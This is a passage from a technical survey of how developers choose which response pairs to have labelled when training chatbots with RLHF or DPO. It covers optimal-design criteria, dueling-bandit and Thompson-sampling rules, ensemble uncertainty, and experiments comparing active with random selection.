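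$$\det\big(M + p(1-p)zz^\top\big) = \det M\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z\big)$$

Picking comparisons one at a time for D-optimality means choosing the one with the largest product of $p(1-p)$ and the variance of the predicted gap. When this product is small, it ranks comparisons in the same order as information gain, but it is calculated with a formula rather than estimated from several trained reward models.

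Near-duplicates lose their value without a separate diversity bonus. Each time a comparison enters the batch, the developer updates $M$, which lowers the variance of every comparison that tests the same direction. In the example, the two weights would be equally certain after 36 labels at $p$ = 0.5 along the poorly known direction. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies D-optimality to each batch in this way, so that annotators can work in parallel instead of waiting for the next question.

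The formula also shows why a good design does not have to consist of comparisons that annotators disagree on. Making two responses more different lengthens $z$, which raises the information, but also widens the reward gap, which lowers $p(1-p)$. If the length of $z$ and the reward gap grow in proportion, the information peaks at a gap of 2.4, where 92% of people prefer the same response and two annotators would agree 85% of the time.

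The design depends on $p$, which itself depends on the weights that the developer is trying to learn. The developer can calculate $p$ from the current estimate of the weights, or leave out the factor $p(1-p)$ and use $zz^\top$ alone. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which also selects annotators by design, keeps the factor and warns that designs without it may not be optimal. In the example, leaving it out makes the 50:50 and 95:5 comparisons along the poorly known direction look equally valuable, although one label on the 50:50 comparison carries about as much information as five on the 95:5 comparison.

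### Choosing prompts that random selection would miss

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can fail. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, two responses to each, and a budget of 100 labels. On 9,999 of the prompts, the better response has more of feature 1, and the responses do not otherwise differ. On the remaining prompt, the better response has less of feature 1 but more of feature 2, which matters more. A random sample will probably miss that prompt, so the reward model learns only that feature 1 is good and picks the wrong response there. The proof shows that this happens at least 98% of the time with these numbers.

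The result depends on scoring the model by its worst prompt. On average, the model in this example is wrong about one prompt in 10,000. The worst case is the right measure if the rare prompt is a dangerous request, but it is a poor measure of everyday quality. The proof also uses almost noiseless labels, with annotators choosing the better response 99.99% of the time.

The algorithm, Active Preference Optimization, finds the pair with the largest $z^\top M^{-1}z$ across all prompts and responses, gets a label, refits the weights and repeats. It would request a label for the exceptional prompt no later than its second query. Das and colleagues prove an upper bound on its worst-case loss of reward. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ labels, so four times as many labels halve it. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry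 model. The bound also grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, $d$. With 4,096 features, $d/\sqrt{T}$ stays above 1 until $T$ reaches about 17 million, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how many labels a real project needs.

The experiments used a simpler version, which leaves out $p(1-p)$ and takes the highest-scoring comparisons in each batch without updating $M$ between them. Skipping those updates brings back the risk of near-duplicates. Because $p(1-p)$ is left out, the selection also doesn't depend on the labels, so the developer could work out the whole sequence in advance.

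The largest gain was on a task in which GPT-2 completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier always marked the more positive text as preferred. A reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the 5,000 comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. GPT-2 trained with an actively chosen 10% beat the version trained with a random 40% by 60 to 40.

On Anthropic's data, with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma, active selection again won by 60 to 40, this time with equal budgets. However, Das and colleagues built the training pool to show the value of careful selection. Comparisons with a small reward gap, as measured by another reward model, made up 56% of the pool and 43% of the collection it came from. They acknowledge that this pool likely hurts random selection.

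### Features from the language model's own gradients

DPO changes the whole language model, and the features that matter may differ between models. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces fixed features with gradients. The gradient of a response's implied reward measures how sensitive that reward is to a small change in each of the model's parameters. For small parameter changes, the difference between two responses' gradients plays the same role as $z$.

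A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, which would make $M$ impossibly large. The researchers therefore computed gradients only for the LoRA parameters, a small added set about 1–2% of the model's size. They then compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles and distances between vectors. They also scaled every gradient to the same length, because otherwise the length of a response affects its chance of selection. The paper contradicts itself on whether the unscaled rule favours short responses or long ones. The selection rule leaves out $p(1-p)$, but it updates $M$ after each pick within a batch.

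In every round, the language model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The algorithm chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 comparisons, a reward model labelled them, and the language model trained on the labels. Lin and colleagues tested three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on summarisation and long-form question answering. The trained model's responses scored higher on average with ActiveDPO than with random choice, Active Preference Optimization or the large-margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues. That rule did worse than random choice on Llama 2. Lin and colleagues report these gains as curves, with no overall figure.

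The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the test had none of the inconsistency of human annotators. This matters because, according to a footnote, selection methods can be expected to perform similarly on very noisy data, and the differences between them also tend to shrink in larger models. Human preference data is noisy, and most deployed chatbots have far more than 7 billion parameters.

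A side experiment supports the idea that selection should depend on the model. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different data and then trained each on three sets of preferences. One set gave the best results for one copy and the worst for the other.

### Wide intervals and undecided comparisons

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D- and G-optimality depend on the width of a confidence interval but not on where it lies. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3 ± 2 for one comparison and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. G-optimality favours labelling the first because its interval is wider, even though the whole interval is above zero, so the developer already knows which response people prefer. The second interval includes zero, so it is still unclear which response they prefer.

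Their design criterion divides the uncertainty about each gap by the size of the gap:

$$\min\, \max_z\; \frac{\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z}}{|\theta^\top z|}$$

They also give a simpler greedy rule, which picks the comparison with the largest difference between interval half-width and estimated gap. The difference is 2 − 3 = −1 for the wide interval and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the narrow one, so the rule picks the comparison with the narrow interval.

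In theory, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal method. For example, $d$ comparisons might each test a different feature, with reward gaps that are all 1 except for one small gap, $\varepsilon$. To identify every winner, a G-optimal method keeps collecting labels for all the comparisons until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule stops collecting labels for the easy ones early and needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and a small gap of 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

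This saving matters only if the developer needs to know which response is better in every comparison. At a gap of 0.1, 52.5% of people prefer the better response, and it would take about 1,500 labels on that comparison to distinguish that from an even split. A chatbot that chose the other response would be almost as good. Reinforcement learning also depends on how large the gaps are, so narrowing the interval that runs from 1 to 5 could be more useful than finding the winner of a near-tie. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the chatbot trained with it.

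A test of the greedy rule used Anthropic's human labels, fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and batches of 50. On average over 50 random splits of the data, the rule was consistently more accurate than random choice, uncertainty sampling, Active Preference Optimization and D-optimality. D-optimality did well early on and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up.

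The reward models then chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models gave higher average scores to the greedy rule's choices than to those of any alternative. The gains over D-optimality were among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals in this test included zero. Both sets of results appear as charts without a headline figure, so they support the direction of the effect better than its size.

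The only test of the design criterion itself was synthetic. In that test, the criterion left the winner uncertain in fewer comparisons than the alternatives did. The test allowed up to 20,000 labels on 100 comparisons, an average of 200 per comparison, whereas RLHF projects usually buy between one and five.

### Designing for the final chatbot

A precise estimate of the weights is only a means to a better chatbot, and some weights affect its behaviour more than others. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore built the final result of DPO into the criterion:

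$$\min\, \mathrm{tr}\big(F\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the chosen comparisons, and $F$ measures how much a change in each direction alters the chatbot's response probabilities. When both matrices are diagonal, the criterion is a sum of variances, each multiplied by the importance of its direction. In the earlier example with $M = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, a 50:50 comparison along the well-known direction would become the better choice if that direction were more than about 80 times as important as the other.

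Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, this quantity divided by the number of labels bounds the chatbot's shortfall from the best achievable result both above and below, up to constants. This shortfall is averaged over prompts and includes DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, so its rate is not directly comparable to the worst-case $1/\sqrt{T}$ of Active Preference Optimization.

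The best design depends on the ideal chatbot, which nobody has yet. The researchers use the starting model instead and prove that the design stays close to optimal if training does not change the model too much. The criterion omits the factor $p(1-p)$, but this makes no difference before training, because DPO's implied reward gaps are then all zero, so the estimated $p$ is 0.5 for every comparison.

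A developer can therefore choose all the comparisons before buying any labels. The language model writes many responses to each prompt, and an optimiser assigns a weight to every possible pair. The developer then draws the whole batch according to those weights and sends it to annotators at once.

In a synthetic test with 200 prompts, 16 responses to each and 12 features, the method reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with Dope, an earlier design method for ranked lists from *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024). It did 58–61% better than ActiveDPO, but the researchers had restricted ActiveDPO to one batch, which removed the retraining between batches that Lin and colleagues designed it around. The simulated data also fit the theory's assumptions exactly.

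Two tests used real language models. In one, GPT-2-large was trained on 175 comparisons of film reviews. The model wrote more positive text for the same drift from its starting point when the design had picked the prompts or the pairs. In the other, Han and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50% or 60% of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's data. GPT-4.1 preferred this model's responses to the dataset's chosen responses more often when the design had selected the training comparisons.

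The test on Anthropic's data used the first 80,400 or 96,480 comparisons in the pool as its baseline, not a random sample. The pool combines data on helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two kinds are stored separately in the file, the first half would be less varied than a random half and easier to beat.

### How well the assumptions hold

All four methods treat the reward as linear, either in fixed features or in gradients that barely change. Two responses that give different dates for Malaysian independence may have nearly identical feature vectors. This makes $z$ almost zero and the comparison appear worthless, although a label on it could teach the model which date is right. Garbled text can have an unusual feature vector, which makes $z$ long and the comparison appear valuable. The factor $p(1-p)$ would lower the score of a comparison between a good response and a garbled one, but three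 of the four methods were tested on language models without it.

The value of lopsided comparisons depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a 50:50 comparison gives 19% less information, but a comparison that attentive people would split 95:5 gives 55% less, because a surprising label is quite likely to be a random answer. In the example with two features, the 95:5 comparison along the poorly known direction would raise the determinant to 10.21, and the 50:50 comparison along the well-known direction would raise it to 10.20, so the 95:5 comparison loses almost all of its advantage.

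Preferences may also fail to fit any set of scores. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the reward should drop by about 0.4 from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, but these three changes must add up to zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this as a limit on what DPO can represent, separate from the error from having too few labels. A better design can reduce only the error from having too few labels.

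Assuming that all annotators share one reward can make a design look more successful than it is. Suppose half the annotators give a feature a weight of +2 and the other half a weight of −2. They will split evenly on comparisons that test it, and after 100 labels the model will estimate a weight near zero with a standard error of 0.2. By any of these criteria, the developer now knows the weight precisely and should spend the remaining budget elsewhere, even though no annotator has a weight near zero.

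For deep networks, the calculation is a local approximation, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good it is. ActiveDPO's guarantee applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one step of the argument has no general proof for transformers, the networks behind modern chatbots. Zhao and Jun avoided the problem by training only the final layer, which kept the features fixed. A developer who trains the whole model can recompute the gradients after every batch, but the annotators must then wait for each training run to finish.

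## Choosing comparisons while the model is being trained

Retraining a chatbot between batches changes what annotators compare, because the new version writes different responses. Most selection rules are based only on how much the reward model would learn from a label. While the chatbot is still improving, the developer also wants labels that help find better responses than it writes now. These aims can conflict when the annotator's choice is hardest to predict for two bad responses, because learning which is worse does little to improve a chatbot that will soon stop writing either.

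### Offline and online collection

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLHF offline if the developer has only a dataset collected in advance, and online if the developer can collect more labels during training. In the simplest online procedure, the current model writes two responses to a prompt, an annotator compares them, and the developer updates the model before the next prompt. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 were a slower version of this procedure.

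Online training tends to produce better chatbots than offline training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the difference by itself. Models trained offline were better at telling which of two responses people prefer, while models trained online were better at writing responses. Using larger models did not seem to close the gap. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesizes that offline methods restrain drift poorly because they never train on the current model's own responses.

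In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that simply sampling fresh responses from the current model, which they call passive exploration, can fail. Suppose only two responses are possible and the starting model almost never writes the better one. Annotators will keep comparing the worse response with itself, and the model will learn nothing from their labels. In the worst case, online DPO can still be well short of the best achievable result after $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ labels, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. That is about 6 labels when $\beta$ is 0.05 and about 134,000 when it is 0.01. The number rises because a weaker penalty makes it worthwhile to adopt responses that the reference model hardly ever writes, and these take longer to find.

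Xie and colleagues add an exploration bonus to DPO's loss, a term that lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference model, leaving more for unusual ones. In a small first experiment, their method matched other online versions of DPO with significantly fewer labels. Zhang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that many such bonuses are hard to estimate from the few labels available during training, and builds one from past preference data instead.

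### The dueling bandit problem

The mathematics of this trade-off predates chatbots and comes from bandit problems, which are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler wants to find the machine that pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. Yue, Broder and colleagues adapted this in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* to cases where nobody can measure a payoff but people can compare two options. Their example was a search engine choosing among several ranking methods. It mixes the results of two methods on one page and treats the user's clicks as a vote. For a chatbot, the options are the possible responses to a prompt.

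The usual measure of failure is regret, which is how far the options shown fell short of the best one. If $a^*$ is the best response and the algorithm shows $a_t$ and $b_t$ in round $t$, a common definition, given by Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\Delta(a_t)+\Delta(b_t)}{2}, \qquad \Delta(a) = P(a^* \succ a) - \tfrac12$$

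Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of people prefer A to B and 95% prefer A to C, so $\Delta$ is 0.23 for B and 0.45 for C. Comparing B with C adds 0.34 to the regret, comparing A with B adds 0.12, and comparing A with itself adds nothing. An algorithm that minimises regret must therefore end up comparing the best response with itself, even though those labels carry no information.

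Minimising regret makes sense for a live service, where the person comparing two responses also wants a good answer. Hired annotators don't need the answers, so a comparison between two bad responses costs the developer no more than any other of the same length. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a second goal, pure exploration, where the only aim is to identify the best option in as few comparisons as possible. RLHF with hired annotators is closer to pure exploration. Methods designed to minimise regret can still be useful, because they concentrate labels on the responses that might be best.

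### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) uses it twice per round, once to choose each of the two options to compare. Suppose people have preferred A to B in three comparisons out of four, and nobody has compared either with C.

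1. For each pair, work out which win probabilities are plausible. For A against B, this is a Beta(4, 2) distribution, which implies an 81% chance that A is the more popular. For the pairs that include C, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.
2. Draw one probability at random for each pair. Suppose the draws are 0.7 for A over B, 0.6 for A over C and 0.3 for B over C. A wins both of its pairings, so it takes the first place in the comparison.
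3. Draw again for A's possible opponents. Suppose B now beats A with probability 0.4 and C does so with probability 0.8. C has the higher draw and takes the second place.
4. Collect a label on A against C, add it to the results, and start again.

If both draws in step 3 had been below 0.5, the algorithm would have compared A with itself. The full algorithm also excludes options that the results so far make very unlikely to be the best. Wu and Liu prove that its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

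Counting wins doesn't work for a chatbot because almost every response is new. A reward model can score new responses, but it normally gives each one a single number. Thompson sampling needs a range of plausible scores for each response to draw from.

### Many reward heads on one shared model

An epistemic neural network supplies that range. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. If a network predicts 0.5 for "rabbit", people may be split or the network may lack data. Its prediction about two people's labels together shows which is the case. If the drawing is ambiguous, the two labels will match half the time. If the network only lacks data, one label could settle the question, so the network should predict that the two labels will always match.

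For preference labels, this joint prediction is a forecast of annotator agreement. If several reward models give a comparison an average probability of $\bar p$, the forecast is

$$\bar p^{\,2} + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2 \times \text{variance}$$

where the variance is the spread of their predictions. The first two terms are the agreement that the average alone would imply. So a high variance means that people probably agree more than the average suggests, but the models don't yet show which response they favour.

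An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the epistemic index, and its output varies with the index where more data could change the prediction. The simplest version is an ensemble in which the index selects the model to use. To save compute, the ensemble can consist of small networks (heads) on one shared language model (the backbone), as in Melo and colleagues' method.

Heads that train on the same numbers and labels could easily end up alike. One safeguard is to make each head the sum of a fixed random part and a trainable part. Suppose one head's fixed part adds 0.5 to a response's reward and another's subtracts 0.5. The trainable parts learn to cancel such differences where there are plenty of labels, but where there are none, the differences remain and the heads' predictions stay spread out.

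The heads can still share any error that comes from the backbone. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles of small heads, and found that the model's size and starting point mattered most. Most earlier studies started from a general pretrained model, and the comparison suggests many would have done better with one already tuned to score responses.

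### A first test with a fixed chatbot

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined these ideas in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro took the place of annotators. The reward model being trained had ten heads on top of Gemini Nano, whose weights stayed fixed.

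Their version of double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes the response it scores highest. It chooses the second response the same way, redrawing if the two are identical. Suppose six heads rank A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first. The annotator will see A and B 71% of the time, A and C 22% of the time, and B and C 8% of the time, and will almost never see the other 97 responses.

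The main rival, called infomax, picks the pair with the highest variance across heads. The two rules can choose very differently. Suppose instead that there are two heads and four responses, with these rewards:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Head 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Infomax picks C and D, where the heads predict 0.95 and 0.05 and the variance is 0.20. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B because one of them must be the best, even though the variance there is only 0.05. A label on C and D could improve the reward model's scores for other prompts, but it wouldn't change which response is best on this one.

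To test each rule, the researchers had the finished reward model choose the best of 100 responses to each new prompt. The simulated annotator then compared the chosen responses with ordinary Gemini Nano responses. Double Thompson sampling did best. According to *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, it needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance of random pairs with 30,000 labels. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers think this may be because it chooses pairs for the information they provide, whether or not that information helps to find good responses.

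### Updating the chatbot after every 64 labels

In the follow-up, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained the chatbot as well. They started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had been trained on example answers but not with RLHF. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, in random order, with one comparison per prompt.

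1. The current chatbot writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. For every pair, 100 heads predict the probability that an annotator will choose the first response. The algorithm selects the pair on which these predictions have the highest variance.
3. A simulated annotator labels the 64 selected pairs.
4. The backbone and a separate main head train on the new labels. Each of the 100 heads then trains with the backbone held fixed.
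5. The chatbot trains on the reward model's predictions. For each prompt, these cover the labelled pair and the pair with the highest and lowest scores. The chatbot then trains on 64 more prompts, again using the reward model's scores.

The researchers calculate that the extra heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters. A hundred complete copies of the model would have 900 billion parameters.

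Step 2 avoids pairs of near-identical responses. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." For a prompt about an article on gold hoarding, both responses in the highest-variance pair gave the same correct reason, but one supported it with a bulleted explanation and the other with quotation. People might well disagree about that pair as a matter of taste.

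Earlier online methods tended to collapse, with the chatbot's win rate falling sharply after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, $\epsilon$, to the training signal:

$$\text{signal for response } y = P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

Each pair enters training in both orders. If the reward model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, the signals without $\epsilon$ are +0.2 and −0.2, which cancel. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, they become +0.21 and −0.19, so on balance training slightly favours what the chatbot already writes. This plausibly stops the negative signals from pushing the chatbot towards text it has never tried, but the paper shows only that the term works. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version also avoided the collapse, but gave a lower win rate.

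The full method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier active methods reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

### What choosing the pairs adds

The tenfold saving reflects differences in both how the offline and full methods collect responses and how they choose pairs. The study also tested two intermediate methods.

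| Method | Who writes the responses | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting chatbot throughout | At random |
| Periodic | A chatbot retrained every 25,600 labels | At random |
| Online | A chatbot updated every 64 labels | Two of sixteen at random |
| Full method | A chatbot updated every 64 labels | Highest variance among sixteen |

Comparing the first and third rows shows the gain from training online, and comparing the last two shows the gain from choosing pairs. Both gains were substantial. The periodic and online methods did much better than offline RLHF, and the full method did better still. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, from the newsletter The Weekly Salt, also notes that the two intermediate methods help but do not match the full method.

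The tenfold saving is hard to divide precisely between online training and pair selection because the results are plotted as curves. If the online method with random pairs needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, for example, online training would account for a fourfold saving and pair selection for another 2.5-fold. Whatever the exact split, pair selection accounts for only part of the saving. Developers who already collect fresh comparisons periodically, as Meta did, can also expect to save less than tenfold, because the offline baseline is weaker than their current practice.

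The comparison between the last two rows is fairly clean. The full method has a more complex main head, but the researchers found that a similar head did not help the other methods. However, the chatbot trains directly on the selected pair, so some of the gain could come from giving it more varied pairs to learn from rather than from more informative labels for the reward model.

The full method uses essentially the infomax rule, which did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Asghari and colleagues do not report testing double Thompson sampling. Infomax may do better in this setting because a chatbot in training gradually stops writing bad responses, so infomax wastes fewer labels on them. It is too early to say which rule is better, especially since *ActiveUltraFeedback* got better results from rules that look for a large difference in quality.

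### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match offline RLHF with a billion labels after only a million, a thousandfold saving. They got this by fitting a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between methods. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve has to extend to 5,000 times that number, where small errors in $b$ greatly change the estimated saving. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

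The formula also assumes that every method's win rate would eventually approach 100%. In the 2024 study, all the curves seemed to level off, which the researchers attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. If the offline method levelled off below the full method, it could not catch up with any number of labels, and the ratio would be meaningless. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the thousandfold saving is a guess about how the curves would continue.

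### Simulated annotators

The labels in these experiments came from a reward model, not from people. This model was trained on real human feedback and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than the Gemma being trained. It scored both responses, converted the reward gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and used that probability to draw a choice at random. Asghari and colleagues chose a larger model so that the simulated choices would be more complex than the chatbot's own reward model could easily represent.

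The simulator produces inconsistent labels, since two draws on a close comparison will often differ. But all its choices come from one set of rewards, as if every annotator had the same tastes, never got tired and never misread the instructions. The reward model being trained also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so its assumption about how people choose exactly matches the simulator. With real annotators, the variance across heads could be a poorer guide to which labels are worth buying.

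The same simulator also judged the finished chatbots on 1,000 new prompts, so a chatbot that had learned to exploit the simulator's quirks would have scored well. This affects all four methods but could favour the ones that learn the simulator's preferences fastest.

Using people would also slow the process down. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and each round has to finish before the algorithm can choose the next comparisons. If 64 annotators worked at once and the slowest took ten minutes in each round, labelling alone would take 52 hours, and the annotators would also have to wait during the updates. Larger batches would reduce the waiting, but annotators would spend more of their time on responses from an outdated chatbot.

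## Whether active selection beats random selection

Random selection is the simplest way to choose comparisons, so a fair test of active selection compares it with a *random baseline* that uses the same training procedure and number of labels. Google DeepMind's method beat this baseline with simulated annotators, and some of the methods based on statistical design beat it on stored human labels, but other studies found no gain. Selecting uncertain comparisons has had mixed results. Pairing a good response with a bad one has improved chatbots much more, although in the largest test a fixed pairing of two models did just as well without any labels.

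### Human labels on summaries

In 2022, Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier attempt to actively select human comparisons for a fine-tuned language model. They used comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' annotators had already labeled, but kept the labels hidden at first. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random, used a selection rule to pick one, and revealed its label. After 4,096 labels, they measured how often a 417-million-parameter reward model predicted people's choices between other summaries.

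They tried uncertainty sampling, the variance of an ensemble's predictions, and a form of Thompson sampling that follows the preferences of one randomly chosen model in the ensemble. None led to significantly higher accuracy than random selection, whether the test summaries came from Reddit or from news articles.

Gleave and Irving think uncertainty sampling failed because it used labels on near-ties. They attribute the other two failures to poor estimates of uncertainty, since the ensemble's disagreement had a correlation of at most 0.36 with the models' actual error, explaining only about 13% of the variation. They did not test whether the shared pretrained network caused the poor estimates, which would have required pretraining several networks.

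The experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. Even with all 92,858 training labels, the same model predicted only 61.8% of people's choices, give or take three points, while guessing would get 50%. So 23 times as many labels can have added at most about 12 points. A selection rule that needed a third fewer labels would have raised accuracy by much less, probably too little to detect in five runs. The rules were also limited to stored pairs, and Gleave and Irving note that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

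Two years later, Melo and colleagues did report a gain on stored human labels. Their selection rule, which adds a bonus for unusual prompts to the expected information gain, cut the labels needed by 33% to 68% on two datasets. It helped even though all their small networks used the same frozen language model, so a shared starting point does not always make active selection useless. The bonus may account for much of the gain, since it doesn't depend on the networks' uncertainty estimates.

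### Responses from the chatbot in training

Oh and colleagues tested active selection in 2026 on four newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used online DPO, so both responses in every comparison came from the model in training. The prompts came from Anthropic's data and from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 instructions. They used the two-step version of Muldrew and colleagues' selection rule, keeping the prompts with the most varied responses and then choosing the pairs with the largest implied reward gaps for labeling. Reward models or models from the GPT-5 family labeled the pairs, and the same judge then compared the trained model with its starting version.

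The study covers 27 combinations of model, judge and prompts, with three runs of each method. The table shows in how many combinations each method had the higher average win rate.

| Judge | Random choice higher | Active selection higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 4 | 5 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 7 | 2 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 0 | 3 |
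| All | 17 | 10 |

Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit. With the GPT-5 judges, active selection looks harmful, since random selection had the higher win rate every time, by 3 to 19 points. After training on actively selected pairs, the largest model beat its own starting version only 49% to 52% of the time, so the training improved it little or not at all.

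The rule may be partly responsible. Muldrew and colleagues had recommended dropping the prompt filter. The filter also narrows the range of prompts the chatbot trains on and could make it worse on ordinary ones.

Active selection did seem to protect some models from collapse. Online DPO sometimes ruined a model's general ability, which Oh and colleagues tracked with seven standard benchmarks. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Beaver still scored the trained model higher than the original more than 70% of the time. With random selection on the harmlessness prompts, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points using Beaver's labels and 12.4 points using DeBERTa's, but it hardly changed with active selection.

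This benefit could be luck, because one run that lost 28 points and two that lost almost nothing would produce the same 9.6-point average drop and the same spread. Active selection also didn't always prevent collapse. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in three of the 27 combinations with active selection, compared with six with random choice. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa's labels, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random choice.

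### Looking for a large gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested nine ways of choosing pairs from a much more varied pool. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the researchers collected responses from 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. The language model Qwen 3 235B scored responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and the response in each pair with the higher average counted as preferred.

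Two new rules favor pairs of responses with a large gap in reward. Both use an ensemble of reward models that gives each response an estimated reward and a margin of error. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair with the largest possible gap, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) draws a random reward from each response's range and takes the response with the highest draw, then draws again and takes the response with the lowest.

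Suppose the ensemble gives four responses these rewards:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ± 0.2 | 2.5 ± 1 | 0 ± 2 | −2 ± 1 |

DeltaUCB picks B and D, because the gap between them could be as large as 3.5 − (−3) = 6.5. DRTS picks A and D about 70% of the time and B and D about 23%. Ordinary double Thompson sampling always picks A and B, the only two that could be best. Infomax, which here means choosing the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities, picks C and D.

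The researchers used the labels from each method to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 with DPO. They tested the trained model on school mathematics, following precise instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, and AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses. They also trained a separate reward model on the same labels and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model picks the better response. The last two columns show gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

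| How the pair is chosen | Average gap in the judge's scores | DPO, mean of four benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four random responses, and one of the others | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Infomax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB, another bandit rule | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
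| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

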